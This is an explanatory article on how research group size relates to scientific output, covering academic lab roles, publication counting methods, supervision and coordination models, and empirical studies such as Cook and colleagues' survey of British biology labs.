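# Research Group Size and Productivity in Academic and Industrial Science

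## Research groups, their members and how output is counted

In academic science, a research group, also called a laboratory or lab, consists of a principal investigator (PI) and the postdocs, students, technicians and other staff who work under the PI. The PI leads the group, raises its money and is responsible for its work. Some groups have only one member, and others have thirty or more. Economists, sociologists and funding agencies have long tried to determine whether large groups produce more or better science than small ones. The question matters to funders, who can spend the same budget on a few large groups or many small ones, and to trainees, who share the leader's attention with more people in a large group. It also arises in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, where one experienced researcher may direct several newcomers' projects at once.

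### The people in a group and who pays them

The PI is usually a professor. *Suggestions on leading an academic research laboratory group* compares the job to running a small business, because the PI sets the direction, monitors progress and has to raise the money for everyone's pay. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the PI's laboratory provides students and postdocs with funding, intellectual direction and a daily working environment, so a trainee who falls out with a PI can lose all three at once.

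Doctoral students work in a group for several years in return for training and a degree. Many hold research assistantships, which the PI pays for out of grants; others teach for their department or bring their own fellowship. The PI gets cheap research labour, though new students need a lot of teaching before they produce much. According to NCSES, the US government's statistical office for science and engineering, federal agencies supported 14% of the country's nearly 600,000 full-time graduate students in science, engineering and health in 2024. More than half of those students were taking master's degrees, however, and master's students do not have to join a research group.

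Postdocs are researchers who already have a doctorate. *The Economics of Postdoctoral Researcher Positions* (Ginther and Rosenbloom, 2025) quotes the official US definition of the post as a "temporary and defined period of mentored, advanced training". Research grants paid for 62% of US university postdocs in 2023 and fellowships or traineeships for only 14%, so most postdocs depend on a PI who has won a grant. The PI gets a trained researcher who costs less than a permanent scientist, while the postdoc accepts modest pay in return for papers, skills and a chance at a faculty job. The standard postdoc fellowship from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, paid $62,652 in the 2025 fiscal year.

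Technicians run equipment and routine procedures. Staff scientists, who often have a doctorate, do research but do not lead a group. Both work for a salary and earn no further credential, and they preserve a laboratory's know-how as students come and go. NCSES's *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows* reports 35,142 nonfaculty researchers with doctorates in 2024, about half the number of postdocs.

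*Women are credited less in science than men* (Ross, Glennon and colleagues, 2022) used payroll records to identify research teams at 20 mostly research-intensive US universities. The teams were made up of PIs who were paid from research grants in every year from 2013 to 2016 and everyone else paid from those PIs' grants. Of the 128,859 people in the 9,778 teams, 35% were research staff, 24% graduate students, 17% undergraduates, 15% faculty and 9% postdocs. These shares count everyone on the payroll at any point in the four years, so they probably overstate short-stay roles, such as undergraduates, compared with a head count on any one day.

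The number of trainees per faculty member has risen, mostly because of postdocs. Ginther and Rosenbloom report 18,101 postdocs at US universities in 1979 and about 68,500 in 2019, nearly four times as many. Over roughly the same period, the number of graduate students about doubled and the number of faculty rose by a little under 90%. Graduate students per faculty member therefore hardly changed, while postdocs per faculty member about doubled. Some of that rise comes from universities getting better at counting their postdocs. Ginther and Rosenbloom thought the number of US postdocs might have peaked in 2019, but NCSES counted a record 69,877 in 2024, along with a record 312,148 doctoral students. The NCSES survey does not cover faculty, so it cannot be used to update the ratio of postdocs to faculty to 2024.

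Petersen, Pavlidis and Semendeferi (2014), in *A quantitative perspective on ethics in large team science*, warned that such growth leaves mentors less time for each mentee. They inferred this from head counts and did not measure anyone's hours. Recently there has also been some movement the other way. By Ginther and Rosenbloom's figures, the number of PIs on NIH grants rose by nearly 8,700 between 2017 and 2022, while the number of graduate students rose by 5,300 and the number of postdocs fell by about 1,100.

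### Project teams in industry and mentoring in alignment research

In industry, the nearest equivalent of a research group is the project team, the people a company assigns to one research or development project. The company pays them from its own budget, so the team's leader does not have to raise money for their salaries. Managers can move people between projects, one person may work on several at a time, and the team often breaks up when the project ends. Much of its output consists of products, processes, patents and internal reports. Counting papers works tolerably for a university laboratory but can miss most of this output.

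In alignment research, the equivalent of a PI is the research lead, who chooses or approves the direction of other people's projects and judges the results. The less experienced researchers whose projects the lead directs are called mentees, a term that also covers a PI's students and postdocs. In a typical mentoring programme, mentees stay for some months, and the programme provides their stipends and workspace. The lead provides direction and criticism, often alongside another job. Because the lead doesn't have to raise money for each new mentee, as a PI must for each new postdoc, the number of mentees is more likely to be limited by supervision time. Supervision time is the hours a week that a leader spends directing mentees, including meeting them and reading their work.

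### Groups, author teams and departments

"Team size" can mean several things. One is the size of the author team, the people named on one paper. They may come from several research groups, and most members of a group may be missing from any given paper. In the payroll data of Ross and colleagues, only 17% of people were named as an author or inventor on any paper or patent from 2014 to 2016: 46% of faculty, 25% of postdocs, 19% of graduate students and 9% of research staff. Some of the others will have appeared on later papers, so the short window exaggerates how many people go unnamed. Timing doesn't explain all of the omissions, though, because in a separate survey of published scientists, 43% of women and 38% of men said that colleagues had at some point left them off a paper to which they had contributed.

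A paper can also have more authors than a research group has members. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, found that British biology groups had an average of 7.3 people, while their papers had an average of 9.3 authors. Physics has more extreme cases. Among the journals and patents that Petersen and colleagues examined, including a leading physics journal, author counts ranged from one to more than a thousand. Yet in a survey of early-career particle physicists, *Results of the 2022 ECFA Early-Career Researchers Panel survey on career prospects* (2024), almost 40% of those in a research group said it had two to five people, and only about 10% said it had more than twenty.

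A department is a different unit again and may hold dozens of research groups. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, used "research group" to mean all the staff whom a university submitted in one subject to the UK's 2008 national research assessment. They estimated a "critical mass" of about six people for applied mathematics and about thirteen for physics. The applied mathematics submissions averaged 18.9 staff, and the largest had 80.3, with part-timers counted as fractions. The estimate may help a dean decide where to add a lecturer, but it has no bearing on how many students a lecturer should take.

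Even specialists sometimes confuse the number of people on a paper with the size of a laboratory. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, compared more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects by the number of people on each. Ginther and Rosenbloom cite the published version of that study for the statement that "larger labs produce incremental science while smaller labs are more innovative", but the study contains no data on laboratory size. A PI with twenty people can publish papers with three authors each, and a PI with two can publish with forty outsiders. The result is therefore not evidence for cutting a laboratory from fifteen members to five. The finding that smaller author teams produce more disruptive work is also disputed. It rests on the disruption index, a citation measure of whether later papers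 cite a work in place of its sources or together with them. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, attribute the finding largely to the longer reference lists of large teams, but *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026) still finds the pattern among papers with equally long lists.

### What researchers count as output

The most common measure is the number of papers that carry the PI's name. This number is easy to collect, but it includes papers to which the group made only a small contribution, such as a sample or an analysis. Cook and colleagues therefore made a second count of only the papers on which the PI was first or last author, because in biology the scientist who led the project is usually listed in one of those positions. About half of the papers met this criterion. The method depends on biology's convention for ordering authors.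 Waltman and van Eck (2015) point out in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* that in fields that list authors alphabetically, the first name on a paper doesn't show who contributed most.

A work's citation count, the number of later papers that refer to it, is meant to measure its influence. Citation counts grow with age and are much higher in some fields than in others. Cook and colleagues divided citations by the years since publication, which roughly corrects for a work's age but not for its field.

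Journal rank is available on the day a paper appears. The usual measure is the impact factor, the average number of citations to a journal's recent papers. It describes the journal rather than the individual paper, and a few heavily cited papers can raise the average even if hundreds of others are rarely cited.

A group also trains people, which none of these measures records. Researchers who study careers often use a survival rate, the share of trainees who meet a stated definition of staying in academic science. This rate counts a student who leaves for a good job in a company as a loss. It also depends on the supply of faculty posts, which the PI does not control.

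### Full and fractional counting

Most papers have several authors, so anyone who counts papers must decide how to credit them. In Waltman and van Eck's example of a paper with five authors, full counting gives each author 1 credit, fractional counting divides one credit equally so that each gets 0.2, and first-author counting gives the first author 1 and the rest nothing. Full counting therefore produces five credits from one paper, and the totals for countries or people add up to more papers than exist. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) records this as a standard criticism.

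The choice of counting method can reverse which group size looks more productive. Suppose a group of five publishes four papers in a year, a group of two publishes two, and every member is an author on all of their own group's papers. Counting the papers on each member's publication list gives four per person in the larger group and two in the smaller one. Fractional counting gives 0.8 and 1.0. The larger group looks twice as productive by the first method and a fifth less productive by the second.

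Fractional counting seems the better choice for this purpose, but it divides credit equally, so a student who spent two years on the work gets no more than a colleague who lent an instrument. *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) describes many other schemes. Some, such as geometric counting, weight authors by their place in the list. *A review of the characteristics of 108 author-level bibliometric indicators* (2014) notes that geometric counting assumes the order of names accurately reflects contribution.

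### Average output, marginal output and the scale exponent

Suppose a group of four people, including the PI, publishes 12 papers in five years. Its average output, papers divided by members, is 3. If a fifth member would raise the total to 13.4, that member's marginal output is 1.4. Average output is useful for comparing existing groups, but a decision about adding a person should rest on marginal output, which can be much lower.

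Researchers often summarise the relation between size and output with the formula

output = *a* × size^*b*

where *b* is the scale exponent. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line, log(output) = log(*a*) + *b* × log(size), and *b* is the slope of that line. Doubling the group multiplies its output by 2^*b*. With *b* equal to 1, output doubles; with *b* above 1 it more than doubles; below 1 it less than doubles. The invented group fits *a* = 6 and *b* = 0.5, so that doubling it multiplies output by about 1.4. The formula also ties the two kinds of output together, because its slope at any size is *b* times the average output at that size. When *b* is 0.5, a newcomer adds roughly half of what the average member appears to produce.

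An exponent below 1 does not necessarily mean that large groups work badly. The table compares the curve with a straight line, output = 8 + size, which describes almost the same group even though each added member raises output by the same amount.

| Members | Curve: papers | Average | Next member adds | Line: papers | Average | Next member adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 12 | 3.0 | 1 |
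| 8 | 17 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 16 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 16 | 24 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 24 | 1.5 | 1 |

The totals differ by at most one paper at these sizes, and average output halves in both cases. Each newcomer on the curve adds less than the one before, as might happen if the PI's supervision time ran short. Every newcomer on the line adds one paper, however large the group, and the average falls only because the PI, who would publish nine papers alone, becomes a smaller share of the group. A researcher who fitted an exponent to either set of totals would get about 0.5. Cook and colleagues found this ambiguity in their British biology groups, where a straight line with a large starting value fitted the paper counts well.

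The invented figures follow one group as it grows, whereas most published figures compare different groups at one time. The difference in output between a group of eight and a group of sixteen may not equal what the smaller group would gain by doubling, because an able leader may both attract more members and raise the group's output. Economists call this problem endogeneity.

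## Models of output as a group grows

A researcher who ruled out endogeneity would still need to explain why output changes as a group grows. Four simple models offer explanations. They differ on whether a group can become too large and predict different patterns in data.

### A leader plus members

The simplest model is a straight line,

*y* = *a* + *bx*

where *y* is the group's output, *x* is the number of members other than the PI, *a* is what the PI would publish alone and *b* is what each member adds. Marginal output is *b* at every size, but whenever *a* is larger than *b*, average output falls as the group grows, as it did in the invented group that publishes 8 + size papers (*a* = 9 and *b* = 1). For British biology, Cook and colleagues fitted a line with 10.1 papers for the PI and 1.9 for each other member over five years.

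In the invented group, the scale exponent (marginal output divided by average output) is one third with four people and two thirds with sixteen, and it approaches 1 as the group grows. If this model is right, fitting the exponent separately to small and large groups should give a higher value for the large ones.

In the model, small groups publish more per person only because a larger share of their members are PIs. A PI alone would publish nine papers, and each additional member adds one, so ten people publish 18 papers as one group and 26 as two groups of five. Splitting the group would gain nothing if the new leader were no more productive than an ordinary member.

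A straight line is also consistent with supervision reducing the PI's own output. If the PI writes *c* fewer papers for each member they direct, the group's output becomes *a* + (*b* − *c*)*x*, which is still a straight line. The slope is the number of papers each member adds minus the number the PI loses by directing them.

### Limited supervision time

Suppose a leader has *H* hours a week for supervision and divides them equally among *n* mentees. Each mentee gets *h* = *H*/*n* hours and produces *q*(*h*), so the total is

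*T*(*n*) = *n* × *q*(*H*/*n*)

Under ordinary assumptions, total output never falls as the leader divides the same supervision time among more mentees. Suppose that a mentee with no supervision produces nothing, so that *q*(0) = 0, and that *q* is concave, which means that each further hour with the same mentee adds no more than the hour before. Output per hour of supervision, *q*(*h*)/*h*, then never rises as *h* rises. Since *n* = *H*/*h*, the total equals *H* × *q*(*h*)/*h*. Adding mentees reduces *h*, so the total either rises or stays the same.

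For example, let *q* be the square root of *h*. If the leader divides 12 hours a week equally, three mentees produce 2 units each, or 6 in total, while twelve produce 1 unit each, or 12 in total. Quadrupling the group halves average output but doubles total output. The scale exponent is 0.5 at every size, so adding a mentee always raises total output.

There is a best number of mentees only if something penalises spreading the time thinly, such as a fixed cost per person. If each mentee's stipend and desk cost the equivalent of one unit of output, net output in the same example is √(12*n*) − *n*, which peaks at three mentees. A research lead whose programme pays the stipends does not bear this cost, and may want more mentees than the programme should fund.

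The other possibility is a minimum useful dose of supervision. A leader may need an hour a week just to keep up with a project before being able to improve it. Let *t* be that minimum, and let

*q*(*h*) = 1 − *t*/*h*

with *q* equal to zero when *h* is below *t*. One unit is then what a mentee would produce with unlimited supervision. This function is not concave over its whole range, because it stays flat at zero before it starts to rise. The total becomes *n* − *tn*²/*H*. Its slope, 1 − 2*tn*/*H*, reaches zero at

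*n* = *H*/(2*t*)

With that many mentees, each gets 2*t* hours and produces half a unit. The table uses *H* = 12 and *t* = 1 to illustrate the model, not to estimate how many mentees anyone should take.

| Mentees | Hours each | Output each | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.0 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 2.67 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.17 | 1.67 |
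| 12 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Total output changes little near its peak, so a leader who takes four or eight mentees instead of six loses only a ninth of it. Each mentee, however, does better the smaller the group is. At the size that maximises total output, each produces half of what they could with unlimited attention, so a programme meant mainly to train people would keep its groups smaller.

The best number of mentees is also sensitive to *t*. It falls from six to three if mentees need two hours of supervision before it starts to help. Time surveys and programme records can suggest values for *H*, but *t* is much harder to observe and presumably differs between a beginner and an experienced postdoc.

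The fall in output beyond six mentees depends on the leader dividing time equally among them. A leader with ten mentees could instead give two hours each to six and none to the other four, which would keep total output at 3.

This model predicts that a group's total output rises, flattens and then falls as mentees join. A comparison of different groups may not show this pattern, because leaders with more hours, or with mentees who need less help, can direct larger groups. If every leader stops at the best number for their own circumstances, every group produces half a unit per mentee, so output is proportional to the number of mentees. Someone surveying these groups would find an exponent of 1 and might conclude that they should all expand, even though no leader would gain from another mentee.

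### Communication between members

People working on the same task have to coordinate. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five people form 10 pairs, ten form 45 and fifteen form 105. If each person produces one unit of output and each pair loses a tenth of a unit to coordination, five people produce 4 units, ten produce 5.5 and fifteen produce 4.5. The one-tenth figure is invented, but any fixed loss per pair eventually exceeds what a newcomer contributes, because the newcomer has to coordinate with everyone already in the group.

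The best-known version of this argument comes from software. Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, argued that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task without communicating, as in reaping wheat. Software requires communication, and Brooks divided the work this adds into training, which grows in proportion to the number of workers, and coordination, which can grow with the number of pairs of workers.

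Brooks's law is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks explains it with the example of a job that three people should finish in four months, but whose first quarter takes two months instead of one. With nine person-months of work and two months left, the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the next month training them, so only the other two make progress. At least seven person-months of work then remain for five people in the last month. The team also has to divide the work again and test it for longer, so Brooks expects it to finish no sooner than the original three would have.

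Brooks's law is about late projects, and it applies in large part because they have a deadline. A month of training takes up much of a four-month project but little of a doctorate. In this respect, a mentoring programme that lasts a few months is closer to Brooks's case than a university laboratory is.

Evidence from open-source software supports the argument that output per person falls as teams grow, but not that extra people make a project slower. Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, studied 201 projects on GitHub, a platform for sharing code, with teams of between 2 and 1,711 people. They counted as team members everyone who had contributed code within a 42-week period. Doubling the team was associated with a 22% to 30% fall in average output per member, depending on the measure, after they allowed for how members edited each other's code. Total output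 therefore still rose by about 40% to 56%, a scale exponent of roughly 0.5 to 0.6.

The fall in average output isn't proof that coordination caused it, either. Large open-source projects may attract many occasional contributors, and a few committed developers plus many occasional ones would produce the same pattern as a PI plus members. A more direct sign that coordination reduces output is that average output was markedly lower in teams whose members more often edited code someone else had written. But it was higher in teams whose members worked on code from more colleagues, so contact with others doesn't always reduce output.

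Other studies of open-source projects have found that output grows proportionally faster than team size. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes one study in which this advantage weakened once a team had more than ten members. Gote and colleagues attribute such disagreements largely to how researchers select projects and define output. Two of their own eight measures suggested a best team size, 7 on one and 19 on the other. They warn against taking either number literally, and the peak disappeared when they accounted for editing patterns.

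A research group avoids most coordination work when its members have separate projects. Ten people on one project form 45 pairs. If they split into two projects of five, they form 20 pairs within projects, and if they split into five projects of two, they form only 5. If ten mentees each have their own project, the essential links are the ten between mentee and leader. The number of these links grows in proportion to the group, and each link takes some of the leader's supervision time, so *H* again limits the group's size, rather than the number of pairs.

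Some shared burdens remain. If everyone presents for ten minutes at a weekly meeting, the meeting lasts 50 minutes in a group of five and 150 minutes in a group of fifteen. Members may also compete for equipment or computing time. But they can also help each other, which the simple pair-cost model leaves out.

### Kenna and Berche's critical mass

Kenna and Berche treated contact between colleagues as a benefit. In *The extensive nature of group quality* (2010), they supposed that each of a group's *N* researchers contributes an amount *v* alone and that each pair adds an amount *w* by working together. The group's total strength is then

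*S* = *vN* + *wN*(*N* − 1)/2

Dividing the group's strength by *N* gives its quality, or strength per head, as *v* + *w*(*N* − 1)/2. Quality rises linearly with group size, whereas average output falls in the leader-plus-members model.

Nobody can work closely with an unlimited number of colleagues, so Kenna and Berche assumed that beyond some size *N*c the group breaks into subgroups. Each person's useful contacts then stop increasing, and quality rises only slowly, through links between subgroups. The relation becomes two straight lines:

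- quality = *a*₁ + *b*₁*N* up to *N*c
- quality = *a*₂ + *b*₂*N* beyond *N*c

The lines meet where *N*c = (*a*₂ − *a*₁)/(*b*₁ − *b*₂), which gives the upper critical size.

The lower critical size, which Kenna and Berche call the critical mass, comes from asking where a new researcher would add most to total strength. Strength is quality times *N*, so a newcomer adds about *a*₁ + 2*b*₁*N* on the first line and *a*₂ + 2*b*₂*N* on the second. These amounts are equal when *N* is (*a*₂ − *a*₁)/(2(*b*₁ − *b*₂)), which is half of *N*c. Kenna and Berche concluded that funders should add people to groups between the two critical sizes in preference to larger groups, and that groups below the critical mass should try to reach it.

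Kenna and Berche tested the model on ratings from the UK's 2008 research assessment, in which expert panels graded each submission. The quality score gives full weight to work in the top grade, three sevenths to work in the second and one seventh to work in the third. The table gives some of their estimates, and those for statistics come from their 2011 paper *Statistics of statisticians*. The last column shows how much of the variation in quality the fitted lines account for.

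| Discipline | Critical mass | Upper critical size | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 2 or less | 4 or less | 29% |
| Economics | 5 ± 1 | 11 ± 3 | 59% |
| Applied mathematics | 6 ± 1 | 13 ± 2 | 74% |
| Statistics and operational research | 9 ± 3 | 17 ± 6 | 60% |
| Biology | 10 ± 2 | 21 ± 4 | 54% |
| Physics | 13 ± 2 | 25 ± 5 | 53% |
| Chemistry | 18 ± 6 | 36 ± 13 | 62% |
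| Medical sciences | 20 ± 4 | 41 ± 8 | 28% |
| Computer science | 6, 16 or 25 | 11, 33 or 49 | 41–45% |

In computer science, three candidate breakpoints fit the data almost equally well. Kenna and Berche took this to mean that the discipline combines several fields with different ways of working. It could also mean that the data do not locate a breakpoint. In pure mathematics they found no breakpoint, and set the upper size at or below four people, the size of the smallest submission.

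Even in applied mathematics, where the fit is best, the evidence for a sharp change is weak. The two lines explain 74.2% of the variation there, but Kenna and Berche report that a smooth logarithmic curve explains 72.8% with fewer parameters. The ratings show quality rising with group size and then levelling off, but they can't show a sharp change at thirteen people.

Another problem with the funding advice is that it compares the two lines at the same *N*, although the larger group has a larger *N*. This hardly matters where quality is flat beyond the upper size, but in applied mathematics quality keeps rising. Contrary to the advice, the central estimates from the 2011 paper (*a*₁ = 5, *b*₁ = 2.5, *a*₂ = 32 and *b*₂ = 0.4) imply that a newcomer adds more strength to a group of forty (about 64 points) than to a group of eight (about 45).

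The ratings also do not show that size causes quality. Strong departments may recruit more people, and panels may favour large submissions. Kenna and Berche replied that such processes would make quality keep rising with size, with no breakpoint. That does not seem to follow, because a department can run out of outstanding candidates or of posts to offer them, and either would also make the curve level off.

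These figures do not apply to single laboratories, because each "group" was a university's whole submission in one subject. Berche, Holovatch and colleagues (2015), in *Academic research groups*, explain that its members were usually permanent staff, sometimes with postdocs, and that this definition does not fit the German system, where groups form around individual senior professors. A submission of thirteen applied mathematicians might contain thirteen PIs, each with students who are not counted. The upper critical size is therefore at most an estimate of how many colleagues a researcher can usefully work with. Berche and colleagues also deny that there is a threshold below which good research is impossible, despite what the term "critical mass" suggests.

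### Adding a middle tier of supervisors

In the supervision model, the leader directs everyone, but in many laboratories postdocs supervise students. Suppose a leader with 12 hours a week gives four hours to each of three senior mentees. Each senior mentee spends six hours a week supervising three juniors, who get two hours each. The group has twelve mentees. If the leader supervised all twelve directly, each would get one hour and, with *t* = 1, produce nothing.

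By the same formula, four hours of supervision gives 0.75 units for each senior mentee and two hours gives 0.5 for each junior. But each senior spends six hours supervising three juniors, which is 15% of a 40-hour week and cuts the senior's own output to about 0.64 units. The seniors will also pass on the leader's direction imperfectly, which lowers the juniors' output. *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms* (Goubko and Mishin, 2008) describes a 1967 model by the economist Oliver Williamson in which only a fraction of a manager's direction survives each layer of a hierarchy. If that fraction is 0.8, the nine juniors produce 3.6 units in total and the three seniors produce 1.9.

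The total is about 5.5, compared with 3 for the best group without a middle tier. Average output is slightly lower, at 0.46 instead of 0.5. The tier raises the total by letting the leader take on more people, without making any of them more productive. The gain depends on the seniors' judgement. If only a quarter of the leader's direction reached the juniors, the total would fall back to about 3. Losses also compound, so if each middle layer passed on 80% of the direction it received, adding a second would leave only 64% of the original.

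A research lead may be unwilling to let senior mentees judge the juniors' results. Suppose the lead spends half an hour a week checking each of the nine junior projects. That takes 4.5 of the 12 hours and leaves 2.5 for each senior. The total falls only from 5.5 to about 5.1, before counting any mistakes that the checking prevents. In this example, the lead can check everyone's results and leave the weekly supervision to others with little loss in the total.

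Economists have not settled how far such a structure can grow. According to Goubko and Mishin, Williamson concluded that loss of control limits a firm's size, while Yingyi Qian found that it does not, using a 1994 model in which managers choose how much effort to put into monitoring. In *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy*, Keren and Levhari (1979) calculated that managers at lower levels should have more direct subordinates than those at higher levels. Their model minimises wages and delays in decisions but leaves out teaching. The most junior people in a laboratory usually need the most help, which is a reason for postdocs to supervise fewer people than this result implies.

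A middle tier also makes the limit on a PI's time harder to find in data. A group of three postdocs and nine students can keep growing past the size at which a group of twelve students would stall, but both have twelve mentees in a simple head count.

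## Counts of laboratories and their papers

The simplest way to look for these patterns is to count the people and papers in many laboratories. Cook and colleagues did this for biology in the UK. In 2012 and 2013 they emailed 2,849 principal investigators and asked how many postdocs, doctoral students, technicians and other staff each had that day. They kept the 398 respondents (14% of those emailed) who had been at the same institution for five years, and downloaded the papers each had published over roughly those five years.

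The groups had between 1 and 31 people, counting the PI, and most had fewer than ten. The average group of 7.3 consisted of the PI, 3.0 doctoral students, 2.1 postdocs and 1.2 technicians and other staff. Groups published an average of 22.0 papers in five years, with a range of 0 to 177.

Larger groups published more, though less than proportionally. The scale exponent was 0.57, so a group twice the size of another published about one and a half times as many papers. Counting only the papers on which the PI was first or last author gave an exponent of 0.56, so minor contributions to other groups' papers do not explain the pattern.

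Group size was a poor predictor of how many papers a particular group would publish, accounting for less than 20% of the variation. In Cook and colleagues' linear fit, five more members went with 9.5 more papers, only about half the standard deviation across groups (18.8 papers).

### Whether each new member adds less

Cook and colleagues fitted three formulas to the raw counts to find out whether new members add less in larger groups or the PI simply publishes more than anyone else. In these formulas, *x* is the number of members other than the PI.

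| Formula | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Straight line, 10.1 + 1.9*x* | −2927.89 |
| Line plus a squared term | −2927.35 |
| Exponential curve | −2927.47 |

The log-likelihood measures how well a formula fits, and values closer to zero are better. By the usual statistical test, an extra parameter has to improve it by about 1.9 to be significant. The squared term improved it by 0.54 and the exponential curve by 0.42, so neither fitted significantly better than the line. The fitted exponential curve was almost straight, although its formula allows a sharp bend. On that curve, a laboratory's first member adds about 2.0 papers over five years and its thirtieth adds about 1.6.

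On the straight line, each new member adds 1.9 papers whatever the group's size, but average output per person falls from 10.1 papers for a PI alone to 3.3 in a group of six and 2.3 in a group of 21.

The test is most informative about groups of up to about ten people, because most of the groups were that small. The data are so scattered that the test could easily have missed a moderate slowdown among groups of twenty or thirty. The line also compares different PIs, so, as in the supervision model, it could look straight even if each PI had a limit.

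In the first version of their paper, Cook and colleagues concluded from the starting value of 10.1 papers that PIs were five times as productive as the average member. According to PeerJ's *Review History* (2015), the reviewer David Currie objected that the regression compares a PI who has a student with a PI who has none. It therefore cannot show what the PI or the student would produce without the other. If supervising reduces the PI's own output, each member contributes more than 1.9 papers. In the published version, Cook and colleagues accept that the PI's contribution in larger groups is unknown.

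### One large group or two small ones

Cook and colleagues concluded that funders would get more papers by supporting more PIs with small groups. In their linear fit, each PI accounts for 10.1 papers over five years and each group member adds 1.9. One PI with ten members would therefore publish 29.1 papers, while two PIs with five members each would publish 39.2 in total. The ten members add 19 papers in both cases, so the difference of 10.1 comes from the second PI.

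That comparison leaves out cost. The second arrangement employs twelve people instead of eleven, and the additional person is a PI. An extra PI adds 10.1 papers and an extra member adds 1.9, so spending on members yields more papers for the same money if each member costs less than about 19% (1.9/10.1) of what a PI costs. The table shows papers per unit of total cost for each arrangement, with the cost of one PI as the unit.

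| Cost of a member, as a share of a PI's | One PI with ten members: papers per unit of cost | Two PIs with five members each: papers per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| 20% | 9.7 | 9.8 |
| 10% | 14.6 | 13.1 |

Cook and colleagues found the same threshold with a different method. They replaced group size with group cost in their regression and found an exponent of 1.0 when a member cost 20% as much as a PI, and 1.5 when a member cost 10% as much. They had no figures for actual costs, but thought a British PI was unlikely to cost more than five times as much as the average postdoc or doctoral student. They also warned that hiring more PIs would probably lower their average quality, and that some kinds of science may need large groups.

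The threshold is less certain than it looks, because Cook and colleagues counted members on one day but papers over about five years. Some groups will have been unusually large or small on the day of the email. Such random error makes a fitted line too flat and its starting value too high, which exaggerates the advantage of small groups. If 30% of the variation in reported size were temporary, for example, correcting for it would change the line to roughly 5.0 + 2.7*x*. Adding members would then produce more papers for the same money than adding PIs, as long as a member cost less than about half as much as a PI. The 30% is hypothetical, but an error of that size would reverse the advice in many places.

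Funders also pay for more than papers. Cook and colleagues note that they left out teaching and what students and postdocs go on to contribute outside academic research. A count of papers doesn't measure how carefully anyone checked them. The pharmacologist David Colquhoun said in Times Higher Education's *Small, medium or large* that he never had more than six people in his laboratory, and usually three, and that even then he found it hard to check all their data while doing his own research.

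### Journal rank, citations and the "10 to 15 members" figure

Larger groups published in slightly higher-ranked journals, and their papers received slightly more citations. The exponents were 0.10 for average impact factor and 0.12 for citations per paper per year, so doubling a group's size was associated with increases of only about 7% and 9%, respectively. Group size explained about 2% of the variation in each measure.

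Cook and colleagues describe these results, too, as diminishing returns, which is misleading because both measures are averages per paper. If papers and citations per paper both rise with group size, total citations rise faster than the number of papers. The exponents for papers and citations per paper add up to about 0.69, so a group twice as large gets roughly 1.6 times the citations. This is still less than double, but large groups are at a smaller disadvantage in total citations than in paper counts.

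Differences between fields may also distort the comparison. In *Revisiting size effects in higher education research productivity*, Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo (2012) found that biochemists in Italian universities published more than twice as many papers per head as plant scientists. An article in biochemistry received about 24 citations over eight years, against about 7 for one in mycology, the study of fungi. Cook and colleagues put all of biology into one regression, which would overstate the effect of group size if biochemists tend to run larger groups and understate it if they tend to run smaller ones.

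The often-quoted advice that a laboratory should have 10 to 15 members comes from an earlier version of this study. Grant's *Lab Size Study Stirs Debate*, an article for *The Scientist* about the preprint, reported that the number of papers rose in a straight line with group size, but that the benefit of extra members for journal rank and citations stopped growing at between 10 and 15 people. The figure therefore applies to journal rank and citations, not to the number of papers. The microbiologist Mark Pallen said at the time that he was not convinced by it.

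In his review of the manuscript, Currie pointed out that the result for journal rank depended on a very small number of large groups, and he suggested taking logarithms to reduce their influence. By his reading of the graph, papers from groups of 10 to 15 people had an average impact factor of about 5.5, compared with 4 for a PI alone, which he thought was an argument for small groups. Cook and colleagues took logarithms and dropped the result of "10 to 15 members" during peer review. The published paper gives no ideal size and does not support citing that range.

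### Postdocs, students and technicians

The number of papers associated with an additional group member varies by role, which a head count doesn't show. Cook and colleagues included each role as a separate variable and found that an additional postdoc was associated with 3.5 more papers over five years, an additional member of other research staff with 2.0, and an additional doctoral student with 1.5. The number of technicians had no measurable association with the number of papers.

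The gap between postdocs and students is expected, because postdocs have more training and many of the weaker students never become postdocs. The gap was smaller, and no longer statistically significant, among papers with the PI as first or last author, so part of the postdocs' advantage may come from work with other groups. Groups with more postdocs also published in higher-ranked journals, while groups with more doctoral students published in slightly lower-ranked ones.

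The difference matters when choosing between adding members and adding PIs. If a second PI would add 10.1 papers, a postdoc yields more papers for the money only if they cost less than about a third as much as a PI. A doctoral student would have to cost less than about 15% as much. This comparison counts only the papers a student produces during the doctorate, which are not the main reason for having students.

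Conti and Liu (2015), in *Bringing the lab back in*, had better records of who worked where. They used complete annual staff lists from the biology department of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1966 to 2000, covering 119 PIs and 5,694 other members. This let them match each laboratory's yearly membership with its yearly papers, rather than rely on a PI's answer on a single day.

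The MIT study also found that postdocs accounted for most of the papers. Howie's *Who to Hire?*, an article for a laboratory supplier, gives the study's estimates as 0.31 additional papers a year for a postdoc and 0.14 for a graduate student. The British figures were more than twice as large, at 0.70 and 0.31. In both places, a postdoc was associated with a little over twice as many additional papers as a student.

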